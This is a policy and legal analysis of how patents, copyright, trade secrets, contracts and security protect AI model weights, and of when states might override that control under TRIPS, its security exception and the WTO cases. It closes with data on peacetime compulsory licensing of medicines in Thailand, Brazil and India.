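# When states override intellectual property for strategic technology and what this means for model weights

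## What protects a proprietary AI model, and what counts as a state overriding that protection?

Intellectual property law gives inventors, authors and companies control over things that others could otherwise copy freely. States create these rights and have also set them aside. Governments have licensed patented medicines to rival manufacturers, confiscated the patents of wartime enemies and directed private factories to fill military orders. Governments now regard advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models as strategic, and a few companies control the most capable ones. Whether a state would respect that control depends partly on what that control consists of, which is less obvious for an AI model than for a drug or a machine.

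### Model weights, and what it takes to run them

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released by the U.S. Copyright Office in May 2025, explains parameters using the function 2x + 5, which has the structure ax + b and the parameters a = 2 and b = 5. The same structure with different parameters gives different results. A large model has billions of parameters, known collectively as its weights, which begin as random numbers. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly run the network on examples, measure how far its predictions miss, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The Office considers the weights, rather than the code, the part that developers are most likely to treat as proprietary. Meta, for instance, let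 anyone read the code for its Llama 3.1 model but required users to accept a licence before downloading the weights.

A model consists of a small "run file" that sets out its architecture and a much larger file of weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* points out that the weights also work with a different run file if the architecture matches. Similarly, Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) notes that anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite the software that runs them, although very small differences sometimes determine whether the model works as expected. Someone who copies the weights therefore has a usable model without having paid to train it.

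Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, show this in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 as examples of models that users can download and run on their own computers. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, calls the marginal cost of reusing or serving a stolen model "negligible". That is fair compared with the cost of training, but serving a very large model to many users still takes a data centre full of specialised chips, software that spreads the work across them, and engineers who keep the system running.

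A copied weights file also captures only one model at one date. Micah Musser, a law student and former analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, attributes AI progress to better data curation, heavy spending on computing, management techniques and technical know-how (the practical knowledge needed to make a technology work). In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) describes the weights as the combined result of these improvements. A state that obtained the file would still need the people and methods to build a successor.

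Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over a network, so customers receive the model's outputs but never its weights. However, a developer can reproduce much of a stronger model's behaviour without access to its weights by training another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

### Patents and copyright

A patent entitles its owner to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In exchange, the owner must publish how the invention works. The right holds only in the country or region that granted it and normally expires twenty years after filing.

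Model weights fit patent law badly. In the US chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), lawyers at Sidley Austin explain that bare numerical values fall outside the categories that can be patented under US law. Methods of training or running a model may qualify, but in *Recentive Analytics v Fox* the federal appeals court for patents refused protection for generic machine learning applied to a new field. The US patent office has since become more permissive, directing examiners to ask whether a claim improves how a computer works. Applicants must also disclose enough for a skilled person to reproduce the invention, and the office's appeal board has rejected AI claims whose specification left out the algorithm. A developer that wants to keep its training methods secret therefore has good reason not to apply.

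Copyright protects original expression against copying, whether or not it is published. Whether weights qualify is unsettled, and most of the legal writing is sceptical. One objection is that US copyright requires a human author, and although developers choose the data and the training method, nobody chooses the individual numbers. Henderson and Lemley liken the developer's role to that of someone prompting an image generator, which the Copyright Office compares to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Another objection is that weights are functional, and copyright does not protect functional elements. Mark McCabe, a former corporate intellectual property counsel, traces this limit to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the US Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system gave no exclusive right to the system. His *Shadow Derivatives* (2026) argues that weights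 are likewise unprotected, because they make a system work and express nothing to a reader.

A reasonable counterargument is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, against verbatim copying even though hardly anyone can read it, and a person who takes a weights file also copies it verbatim. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not a translation of any human text. They also consider whether a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. That claim would be awkward because developers mostly do not own the data, and it would help the writers who are suing them on the theory that models contain copies of their books.

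Whether a model's weights contain copies of the works used in training is a separate dispute. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) treats the extraction of memorised text from a model as evidence that its weights encode that text in some form. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), however, the English High Court held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce the works used in training, a finding that Getty has permission to appeal. The outcome of this dispute will affect what developers owe to authors but will not settle whether developers own the weights. As of mid-2026, no US court had squarely recognised copyright in weights.

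Other legal systems may protect weights in slightly different ways. When a computer generates a work without a human author, UK law treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author, as Chambers explains. A developer could invoke this provision for weights, but nobody has tested the argument, and the UK chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* records a government proposal to remove the provision. The European Union has a fifteen-year right for databases. Wolters Kluwer's contributor thinks weights might qualify, although the EU's Court of Justice counts only investment in gathering or presenting existing material, not in creating it. Even if they do, the right belongs only to makers based in the EU, which excludes developers based in the United States or China.

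A Chinese court has gone further than most in protecting weights, using unfair-competition law. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a rival app that had launched a similar effect to Douyin's for turning selfies into animated characters. The court found the two apps' models largely identical in architecture and internal data. According to the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025), it protected the architecture and parameters as a competitive interest and declined to apply copyright. The European Commission (2025) has since included a case with facts like these in a list of eight typical Chinese unfair-competition cases. However, both parties were companies, and a rule about fair dealing between competitors does not obviously restrain a government.

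### Trade secrets, contract and security

The main legal protection for closed weights is trade secret law. US federal law defines a trade secret as information whose owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and which has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily work it out. Protection requires no registration and has no fixed term. In *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* (2025), John Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering at UCLA, argues that a company can own a secret it does not itself understand, which is roughly the position of any developer with respect to its weights. His reason is that the statutory definition depends on what outsiders know, not on what the owner knows. He also notes that the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a federal crime to steal a trade secret for the benefit of a foreign government.

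Trade secret protection lasts only as long as the secret. It gives no claim against a competitor who develops the same thing independently or reverse-engineers it from a product obtained honestly, and publication ends it altogether. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) discusses a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and observes that forced publication differs from an ordinary taking of property because it would extinguish the secret rather than transfer it to anyone. Under English law, a company that shows its secrets to a regulator in confidence keeps its protection, but one that releases its weights openly generally loses it.

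Contracts fill some of the gaps. OpenAI's 2023 terms barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models, and Google's 2024 terms for its Gemini models also barred attempts to extract the weights. Licences for open-weight models impose conditions too. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) lists limits on commercial use, volume caps and, in some cases, bans on training a competing model. McCabe argues that such agreements now provide much of the protection that intellectual property law does not.

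Contracts and licences may not protect a model well. A contract binds only its parties, so it does not bind a stranger who finds the weights or outputs online. Some US courts will not enforce a term that forbids copying material that copyright does not protect. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that standard open-source licences have a related problem, because they rely on copyright, which may not cover model weights. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms of use. Meta sent takedown notices in 2023 to websites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

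The remaining protection is physical and digital security, which includes encrypting the weights, restricting which employees can access them, monitoring for attempts to extract them, and serving the model only over a network. Some developers can withstand stronger attackers than others. A company that neglects security may also fail the "reasonable measures" test and lose trade secret protection. Security is the only one of these protections that works without a court, which matters when the adversary is a government.

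### Five kinds of override

From here on, "override" means any act by which a state uses, transfers or blocks privately controlled technology without the owner's consent, with or without payment. International rules, mainly the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement, permit some overrides and forbid others. The five kinds below differ in what the state does and which protection it overrides.

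| Override | What the state does | Which protection it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing to others | Permits a third party to use the technology, normally for payment (a compulsory licence) | The owner's right under patent or copyright to refuse |
| Use by the state | Uses the technology itself or through contractors (government use) | The same right to refuse, as against the state |
| Outright seizure | Takes ownership of the rights, or possession of the files and machines | Patents and copyright if it takes the rights; secrecy and security if it takes the file |
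| Ordering the owner to act or stop | Commands the company to supply, disclose, change or withhold the technology | Security, because the owner must open the door, and any contract that conflicts with the order |
| Tolerating or carrying out copying | Steals the technology, or lets others copy it and declines to enforce the owner's rights | Security and secrecy; contract does not reach a copier who never agreed to it |

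The first two work well when the technology is already public. A manufacturer with a compulsory licence for a drug can start from the published patent. A compulsory licence for a closed AI model would give its holder permission to use a file that is still on the developer's servers, so for the licence to be useful, the state would also need to order the developer to hand over the file, or seize it. If neither patent nor copyright protects the weights, and a government already has the file, there may be no exclusive right for a compulsory licence to override, and the owner's remaining claims would rest on trade secret law and contract.

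An order to give the weights to a government agency in confidence could preserve the trade secret, whereas an order to publish them would destroy it. Whether the US government would have to compensate the owner is a constitutional question. An order may also give the state nothing. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a system in which developers would need official approval before training a model, releasing its weights or selling access to it. A refusal would count as an override because it blocks the owner's use, but the owner would keep the file and no one else would get it. Evidence that states readily issue such refusals is therefore weak evidence that they would take the weights.

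### Which state, whose technology, where, and under what pressure

What a government can do also depends on its relation to the company. The home state has legal authority over the company that developed the model, so it can order the company to act and punish its managers if they refuse. A host state is a foreign state where the weights are stored. It may have little authority over the parent company, but it can send officials into the data centre. One model can have several host states because, as *CloakLM* notes, developers serve models from rented chips, shared facilities and widely scattered sites. A state that is neither home nor host can suspend any patents or copyrights that exist within its borders, but to get the weights it must buy them, persuade someone to hand them over, or steal them.

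The pressure on states varies just as much, from a trade quarrel to an epidemic to a war. The question is therefore whether a particular state, under a given level of pressure, would override a company's exclusive control of a powerful model, given which state has authority over the company and where the weights are. A health ministry that licenses a foreign drug patent in peacetime and a wartime government that commandeers a domestic factory both override private control, but we can infer little from either case about whether a host state would seize a foreign company's servers.

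## What do international rules allow a state to take?

The main international rules are in the TRIPS agreement, which the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) concluded in 1994. Each member must protect patents, copyright, trade secrets and several other rights in its own law. TRIPS sets the minimum standards for that protection and allows exceptions only under provisions that lawyers call the TRIPS flexibilities. Article 1.3 of the current text, the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), requires a member to give this protection to the nationals of other members. A government that takes technology from one of its own companies is therefore bound by its own constitution and statutes, but generally not by TRIPS. Because members owe these obligations to each other, a foreign company cannot bring a WTO case itself and has to persuade its government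 to bring one.

### Patents

Article 31 covers any use of a patent without the owner's permission, whether by a government or by someone it authorises. It sets conditions but does not list acceptable reasons, so a government does not need an emergency to issue a compulsory licence.

The government must consider each case on its merits, which makes a blanket licence over a whole field of technology hard to defend. Whoever wants the licence must first have tried and failed to get one from the owner on reasonable commercial terms within a reasonable time. The government may waive this step in a national emergency, in another case of extreme urgency, or where the use is public and non-commercial. A ministry that runs a patented method for its own purposes can therefore qualify for the waiver without an emergency or extreme urgency. The government must still inform the owner, as soon as practicable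 in an emergency and promptly if it knows that it is using a valid patent.

The licence may cover only the purpose for which the government granted it, and it must be non-exclusive, so the owner can go on using and licensing the invention. It must mainly supply the domestic market, and it must be open to termination once the circumstances that led to it have ended and are unlikely to return. The owner must receive "adequate remuneration", which takes into account the economic value of the licence, and a court or a separate higher authority must be able to review both the licence and the payment. TRIPS does not define "adequate", but Russia's 2022 decree setting the payment at zero for owners from countries it calls unfriendly is hard to reconcile with the word.

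If a court or agency has found that the owner behaved anti-competitively, the member can skip the prior negotiation and the preference for domestic supply, and can take the misconduct into account when it sets the payment. A company whose patented improvement would infringe an earlier patent can also obtain a licence to the earlier patent if the improvement is an important technical advance of considerable economic significance. In return, it must license its own patent on reasonable terms.

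Article 31(c) puts a tighter limit on semiconductor technology. A member may authorise its use without the patent holder's consent only for public non-commercial purposes or to remedy an anti-competitive practice, and Article 37.2 extends the limit to chip layout designs. A government could use Article 31 to have chips made for a public research computer, but not to establish a domestic chipmaker that sells commercially. This matters for AI because a copied model needs chips to run. The limit does not cover software, so TRIPS protects patents on AI chips more strongly than patents on methods of training models. A statute that allowed compulsory licences only for AI patents would face an objection under Article 27.1, which forbids discrimination between fields of technology.

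A compulsory licence is of little use to a country that cannot make its own medicines, and the rule on domestic supply stopped other countries from licensing production mainly for export. Article 31bis, which took effect in 2017, lifts this restriction for pharmaceuticals, and countries do not need a WTO body's approval to use it. The importing country notifies the WTO of the product and the quantity it needs, and confirms that it lacks the capacity to make the product (least-developed countries are presumed to lack it). If the product is patented there, the importing country must also have granted a compulsory licence or intend to grant one. The exporting country then licenses a manufacturer to make only that quantity, export all of it, and label it so that buyers can tell it apart. The patent owner is paid once, in the exporting country, at a rate that reflects the value to the importing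 country.

Article 31bis has no counterpart for other technologies, so a government could not license AI patents to a domestic company mainly to supply countries that are unable to build their own models.

### Trade secrets

For closed models, trade secrets are the more important right, and TRIPS has a gap in its rules on them. The table compares the TRIPS provisions on use without consent.

| Right | What TRIPS provides on use without the owner's consent |
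|---|---|
| Patents | Article 31 permits it on conditions |
| Chip layout designs | Article 37.2 applies most of the same conditions |
| Trademarks | Article 21 forbids compulsory licences |
| Copyright | Article 13 permits exceptions in special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the owner |
| Trade secrets | No provision that permits or forbids compulsory licences |

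Article 39 protects "undisclosed information", which it defines much as US law defines a trade secret. The holder must be able to prevent others from acquiring, disclosing or using the information without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote defines this phrase to cover at least breach of contract, breach of confidence and inducing someone else to commit either. It also covers third parties who acquire the information when they know of such conduct or are grossly negligent in not knowing.

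Companies that oppose compelled sharing argue that TRIPS forbids states to override trade secrets. The negotiators wrote detailed conditions for overriding patents and none for trade secrets, so on this view they did not intend to allow it. Several academic lawyers disagree. Olga Gurgula and John Hull argued in 2021 for compulsory licences of trade secrets to transfer the technology behind Covid-19 vaccines. *Compelling Trade Secret Sharing* (Levine and Sarnoff, 2023) reaches the same conclusion from the wording of TRIPS, its drafting history and the general principle that an interpreter should not add terms that the parties left out.

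The table shows a weakness in the industry reading, because the negotiators explicitly forbade compulsory licences for trademarks but not for trade secrets. The scope of each right also offers a good explanation for why patents needed Article 31 and trade secrets did not. Article 28 lets a patent owner stop almost any unauthorised use, so a government needs an express exception before it can permit one. Article 39 gives a narrower right, against dishonest commercial conduct, and a regulator that orders a company to produce a document is not obviously engaged in commerce. A complete ban on compelled disclosure would also be hard to reconcile with TRIPS's requirement that members let courts order a party to produce evidence, with protection for confidential information where appropriate.

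The permissive reading is weaker when the government passes the secret to a competitor, because the competitor's use is commercial and the owner can no longer prevent it. A government could reply that obeying a lawful order is an honest practice, but if that were always enough, any government could avoid Article 39 by passing a law first. The negotiators had this danger in mind for one kind of information, secret test data on new medicines and farm chemicals. Article 39.3 requires regulators who receive such data to protect it against unfair commercial use. They may disclose it only where necessary to protect the public, or if they have taken steps to prevent such use.

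TRIPS probably lets a government require that a trade secret be disclosed to it in confidence. It may also let the government pass the secret to a licensee on controlled terms. The case that it allows the government to publish the secret is weaker still. No WTO panel has decided the question.

The terms of a compulsory licence would affect how easily a government could defend it. Levine and Sarnoff believe that international law does not require compensation, at least when a government acts to protect public health, but they recommend that governments normally pay a reasonable amount. Payment would also help a government defend itself against expropriation claims, which many investment treaties let foreign companies take to arbitration. Levine and Sarnoff expect such claims to fail, particularly where the company has received some compensation. A licence that also bound the recipient to secrecy,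 limited the purpose and allowed review would follow the model of Article 31 and be easier to defend. However, their argument is about health, and it is less certain to apply when a government wants a foreign company's technology for economic advantage.

Levine and Sarnoff also distinguish recorded information from know-how that exists only in people's heads, which they think is much harder to compel, legally and practically. Model weights are recorded information, but most of the skills needed to train the next model exist only as know-how.

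### The security exception

A measure that breaches all of these rules may still be lawful under Article 73, the security exception. Article 73 allows a member to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and to carry out its obligations under the United Nations Charter. It also allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action relates to nuclear materials or to the arms trade and military supply, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

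The provision on military supply may not cover model weights, even those an army wants to use. It refers to "traffic" in arms and in "other goods and materials", and a file of numbers on a server is probably neither. A government that took weights would therefore be more likely to rely on the provision for war and emergencies.

The phrase "which it considers" led many governments to conclude that they alone could judge whether the exception applied. The WTO's older agreement on trade in goods contains an identical exception, and *COVID-19, Pandemics, and the National Security Exception in the TRIPS Agreement* (Oke, 2021) traces how states used it. Ghana boycotted Portuguese goods in 1961 over the situation in Angola and declared itself the sole judge of its security. After the United States embargoed Nicaragua in 1985, a panel heard the complaint, but its mandate barred it from examining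 the American justification, so it could not find the embargo lawful or unlawful.

A WTO panel first interpreted the exception in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking or diverting Ukrainian road and rail shipments to Kazakhstan and other countries. According to the WTO (2019) report on the case, Russia did not contest the substance of the complaint but argued that the panel had no jurisdiction to go further because Russia had invoked the security exception. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not review the matter.

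The panel rejected both arguments but still ruled for Russia. It held that the exception is not totally "self-judging" and that an emergency had existed since 2014, according to excerpts in IELP Blog's *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019). *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case note on the ruling, calls it unusual for a WTO panel to find no inconsistency in a respondent's conduct.

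A year later a second panel applied the same reasoning to TRIPS. Its report, the WTO's *Saudi Arabia – IPRs* (2020), sets out four questions:

1. Was there a war or other emergency in international relations?
2. Did the state act during it?
3. Has the state explained its essential security interests well enough for a panel to check whether they have any link to the action?
4. Is the action so remote from the emergency that the state could not plausibly have considered it necessary?

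The panel answers the first two questions objectively. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes qualify only if they give rise to defence or military interests, or to interests in maintaining law and public order. The last two questions leave much more to the state's judgement. Russia passed the third even though it never expressly stated its interests, and the Saudi panel described the requirement as "not a particularly onerous one". Abbott (2020) points out in *The TRIPS Agreement Article 73 Security Exceptions and the COVID-19 Pandemic* that an action does not need to be reasonable or the least harmful available, only plausibly related to the emergency.

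The Saudi case shows where that limit lies. On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. The Qatari broadcaster beIN held the rights to show major sporting events in the region, and that August a pirate service called beoutQ began transmitting its programmes. Qatar complained, and the panel found that Saudi Arabia had breached TRIPS in two ways. Official measures had prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to enforce its rights in court, and the Saudi authorities had not prosecuted beoutQ despite evidence that people under Saudi jurisdiction were running it.

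The panel accepted the security defence for the measures that kept beIN from hiring lawyers. It considered the cutting off of relations a clear sign of an emergency. Saudi Arabia had expelled Qatari nationals and banned them from entering, and denying them the use of its courts could plausibly be part of the same policy of ending all contact.

The panel rejected the security defence for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute, because it found no rational connection between letting the piracy continue and protecting the country from terrorism. Prosecuting a pirate would not have required anyone in Saudi Arabia to deal with a Qatari. The piracy also hurt rights holders from countries outside the dispute, including European football leagues.

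For a foreign technology owner, the accepted half of the ruling is more worrying. During a serious enough rupture, a state can close its courts to the other side's companies, which then keep their rights on paper but cannot enforce them there. The refused half protects third-country companies. A state that let its companies copy every foreign AI model, whatever the developer's nationality, would struggle to justify this by a crisis with one country.

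### Whether a pandemic is an emergency in international relations

The pandemic raised the question of whether Article 73 covers an emergency without an adversary. Abbott, a professor of international law, argued in 2020 that it does. The World Health Organization had declared an international public health emergency that January, countries were competing for scarce medicines and vaccines, and the UN Security Council had resolved in July that the pandemic was likely to endanger international peace and security. Abbott also rejected the objection that Article 73 doesn't apply because Article 31 already deals with emergencies.

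Oke is more doubtful. The panel in the Russian case linked "emergency in international relations" closely to armed conflict, and it is unclear whether a disease fits. Oke accepts that a pandemic might qualify for a state where it threatened law and public order. He also doubts that the exception would help much, because a country that suspends patents still needs a factory to make the products.

Oke's argument fits the wording better. Competition for vaccines is close to the kind of economic difference that the Russian panel excluded, and a health declaration alone does not establish a defence or public order interest. But a severe outbreak that caused disorder would count as "general instability", and the state would then benefit from the panels' lenient approach to the later questions. No panel has had to decide this, and in 2022 WTO members instead agreed a narrow decision on patents for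 Covid-19 vaccines.

The same argument could arise over AI. A government that believes a neighbour is about to use advanced models in a military confrontation has a defence interest, whereas one that is merely falling behind a commercial rival has an economic complaint. If relations are already tense, the government may not have to wait for fighting to start. However, it has to act during the emergency, so it could not justify taking weights in calm times as a precaution against a possible later crisis.

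### What enforcement amounts to

WTO enforcement is slow even when it works. The complaining government holds consultations, a panel hears the case, and either side may appeal. The report takes legal effect once the members adopt it. The complainant can eventually seek permission to retaliate against the losing state's trade.

WTO appeals have stalled because members could not agree on appointments to the Appellate Body, the organization's standing appeal court. Members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal against it is pending, so a losing state can block a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Saudi Arabia appealed in July 2020. The appeal was never decided, and according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), Qatar agreed in April 2022 to end the dispute and not to seek adoption of the report. The only panel ruling on Article 73 is therefore persuasive but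 not binding.

Some states have agreed to use arbitration in place of an appeal. The European Union and China did so in a dispute over Chinese measures affecting intellectual property, and World Trade Scanner reports that the EU took the panel's 2025 report to the arbitrators. This arrangement requires both governments' consent, which a state that has just seized a foreign company's technology has little reason to give.

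WTO law also allows "non-violation" complaints, in which a government challenges a measure that breaks no rule but deprives it of a benefit it could reasonably have expected. TRIPS ruled these out for its first five years, and members then kept renewing a promise not to bring them. Their ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, closed on 30 March 2026 without a renewal. Gervais (2026) observes in *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired* that the lapse attracted less attention than the end, at the same time, of a ban on customs duties for digital transmissions.

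Members disagree about whether they can now bring non-violation complaints. The United States and Switzerland have long held that these complaints become available as soon as the moratorium ends. South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026), a brief from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, defends most other members' view that the complaints remain unavailable until ministers agree by consensus on their scope. The wording of Article 64 supports the American position more than South Centre acknowledges. The article applies the ordinary dispute rules to TRIPS except where it provides otherwise, and its exception for non-violation complaints was to last five years. Members need consensus to extend that period, but not to let it end. The history of the negotiations and more than two decades of practice support the opposing view. South Centre accepts that the political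 restraint on bringing a complaint has gone. If a member brought one, a panel would have to settle the legal question.

A rush of cases seems unlikely, and IELP Blog's *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026) does not expect one. But the moratorium's lapse matters for the gap in the rules on trade secrets. If TRIPS does not forbid a government to compel the transfer of a secret, the owner's home state could now try to argue that the transfer still deprived it of a benefit it had bargained for. Winning would gain it less than winning an ordinary complaint, because a state that loses a non-violation case does not have to withdraw its measure. The threat of a case might still deter a smaller country from doing what the agreement permits, which is South Centre's main worry.

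### An order to hand over weights

Suppose an American developer keeps a copy of a closed model in a data centre abroad, and the host government orders the developer to hand over the weights.

Patents would be only a minor obstacle if the government wanted the model for its own non-commercial use. It could use any patented methods involved in running the model without negotiating first, provided it told the developer promptly, paid, and allowed a review. The order to hand over the file would still need a separate basis in the host state's own law.

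Copyright would matter only if weights qualify for it. TRIPS requires members to protect computer programs as literary works but excludes "mathematical concepts as such", and it does not settle which category weights belong to. If they do qualify, the government cannot use Article 31 and has to rely on the narrower exceptions in Article 13. A safety agency that ran tests on the model would have a reasonable case, but running it for the whole civil service instead of buying subscriptions would conflict with the developer's normal way of making money.

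Under the trade secret rules, the outcome would depend mainly on who received the file. An order to deliver it to an agency that kept it confidential would probably comply with Article 39. If the agency passed it to a domestic AI company, the developer's government would have a serious argument that the host state had destroyed the protection it was required to provide. Publishing the file would be even harder to defend.

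The host would also need to treat developers alike. Articles 3 and 4 prohibit a member from protecting foreigners' intellectual property less well than its own nationals', or one foreign country's less well than another's. An order that applied only to American models, or that exempted a domestic developer, could breach these articles even if a general order would have been lawful. A developer that won in the host's courts might still not get the file back. If a member's law does not allow the usual remedies against the state, Article 44.2 lets the member offer a declaration and adequate compensation instead.

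The security exception could excuse any of these breaches, depending on the circumstances. A host would fail the first of the four questions if it was on normal terms with its neighbours and the United States and simply wanted the capability. A host that had broken off relations with the United States would very likely pass. A host that took the model to defend itself in a war with a third country would probably pass too, since Article 73 does not require the emergency to involve the owner's home state.

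The United States would be poorly placed to object. In the Saudi case, the USTR maintained in its *Third Party Submission of the United States of America* (2019) that Article 73 is self-judging, and Abbott argues that this should prevent the United States from challenging another state that invokes the exception. A panel might not accept that argument, but the host would make it. Even if the complaint succeeded, the panel would only recommend that the host bring its measures into conformity with TRIPS, and the host could block that recommendation by appealing. By then the host would have had the weights for a year or more, long enough to copy and use them.

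## How often do governments issue compulsory licences in peacetime, and what does it cost them?

TRIPS lets a government license a company's patent to someone else for almost any reason, provided it follows the procedure and pays the company. Governments seldom use this power. Medicines Law & Policy, a research group, maintains the fullest record of its use in a public database. *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines* (Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues, 2026) adds 16 missing cases found in the medical and legal literature and analyses the whole record from 2001 to 2024.

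### Ninety-one licences in 24 years

Dunn and colleagues count an "instance" whenever someone formally requests a compulsory licence for a specific patented medicine for human use, or a government issues one or announces that it intends to. A patients' group's unanswered petition to a health ministry therefore counts the same as a licence that supplies a whole country. An instance is "executed" only if the government issued the licence, but the government may not have bought anything under it.

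| Countries | Instances | Licence issued | Not issued | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 43 | 18 | 23 | 2 |
| Developing | 94 | 61 | 26 | 7 |
| Least-developed | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| WTO observers | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 149 | 91 | 49 | 9 |

Governments issued 91 licences in 24 years, which is just under four a year, or roughly one every 45 years for each of the WTO's 166 members. Activity peaked between 2003 and 2008, when developing countries were licensing HIV drugs. The rate has since fallen. Governments issued about 79 of the 113 licences proposed up to 2016, but only 12 of the 36 proposed from 2017 to 2024, and nine of the 36 are still undecided. Least-developed countries hardly appear in these figures because TRIPS lets them leave drug patents unenforced until at least 2033, and almost all of them have claimed that right.

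High-income countries accounted for 15% of instances from 2005 to 2014 and 54% from 2015 to 2024, but not every instance leads to a licence. These countries issued 18 of the 91 licences over the whole period. Part of the recent rise comes from patients' groups asking for expensive cancer and rare-disease drugs. Such groups were behind 32 instances worldwide, and governments issued a licence in three of them.

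Contested compulsory licences can be rare in rich countries. Since 1949, the German Federal Supreme Court has approved one under the current patent statute in only one case, according to *AIPPI Q293* (2026), a post by the law professor Thomas Cotter on Comparative Patent Remedies. That licence kept raltegravir, an HIV medicine, on sale in Germany when a patent suit threatened to remove it. The German figure counts only licences that reached the highest court, so it is not directly comparable with the 91.

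Both counts exclude a more routine kind of override. A US statute lets the federal government and its contractors use any US patent without asking the owner, and standard procurement clauses give contractors permission to do so in advance. Dunn and colleagues leave out these standing permissions because they fall under a different article of TRIPS. Cotter observes that the government uses the statute fairly often but has never used its power to license inventions made with federal research money. A low count of compulsory licences therefore does not show that a government rarely uses other people's patents.

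### Thailand, Brazil and India

Thailand's health ministry licensed seven drugs for government use. It began in November 2006 with efavirenz, Merck's HIV drug, and in January 2007 added Abbott's HIV drug lopinavir/ritonavir and the heart drug clopidogrel. Because the use was public and non-commercial, the ministry did not have to negotiate with the patent holders first. It set the royalty for these three drugs at 0.5% of the value of generic sales and bought an Indian version of efavirenz for about half Merck's price.

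Abbott responded in March 2007 by withdrawing its applications to register seven new medicines in Thailand, including a version of lopinavir/ritonavir that did not need refrigeration. The US government placed Thailand on its Priority Watch List for intellectual property, according to Li and Guo (2025) in *Compulsory licensing of pharmaceuticals during public health crisis*. It also withdrew tariff preferences from some Thai exports. Yamabhai, Mohara and colleagues (2011), in *Government use licenses in Thailand*, set out to weigh that loss against the health benefits. The ministry nevertheless licensed four cancer drugs in January 2008. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*, a systematic review, reports that over five years an estimated 84,158 more patients would have access to the seven licensed drugs and the government may have saved about $370 million.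 Both estimates rest partly on projections.

Brazil issued its efavirenz licence in May 2007, after long negotiations with Merck failed. The country gives free HIV treatment to everyone who needs it, and in 2006 it paid $580 per patient per year for the drug. According to *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil*, this was less than the $697 Merck charged middle-income countries with similar infection rates, but more than generic manufacturers charged. Merck offered a 30% discount, but Brazil wanted the much lower price that Thailand was paying. The licence set a 1.5% royalty, and Brazil imported Indian generics for about $165 per patient per year. *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs* puts the saving at roughly $30 million a year. Merck protested, but the United States did not impose trade sanctions. Brazil's state laboratory had to work out for itself how to make the drug, and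 did not deliver its version until 2009.

In India, a private competitor, the Indian generic manufacturer Natco, applied for a compulsory licence for the cancer drug sorafenib after Bayer refused it a voluntary one. Bayer sold the drug there as Nexavar for 280,428 rupees a month, then about $5,500. In March 2012 the patent office granted the licence because Bayer was supplying only about 2% of the patients who needed the drug, charged a price that was not reasonably affordable, and imported the drug instead of making it in India. Natco could charge at most 8,880 rupees a month and had to pay Bayer 6% of its net sales, which an appeal tribunal raised to 7%. Bayer also lost in the Bombay High Court, and in December 2014 the Supreme Court declined to hear its case. The US government and the drug industry objected, and India stayed on the US Priority Watch List. The patent office later refused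 similar applications for two other drugs, dasatinib and saxagliptin.

The licensees paid very little in royalties, because each royalty was a small percentage of the generic price. Seven per cent of Natco's maximum price is about 620 rupees per patient per month. A German court would probably award more. In the raltegravir case, the Patent Court asked what reasonable parties would have agreed, and the German lawyers whose article Cotter discusses argue that an owner who has been exploiting a monopoly should get more than the usual rate.

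However, a licence does not guarantee a low price. Li and Guo cite research that found licensed HIV drugs in developing countries cost more than the average procurement price in 63% of cases.

### Threatening a licence

Of the 49 instances that ended without a compulsory licence, 23 ended because the company made an offer. Dunn and colleagues record 14 price cuts, eight voluntary licences and one donation. The company has good reason to settle, because a discount costs it some revenue in one country, whereas a compulsory licence brings in a competitor and gives other governments an example to follow. The government gets cheaper drugs without a court case or a trade dispute.

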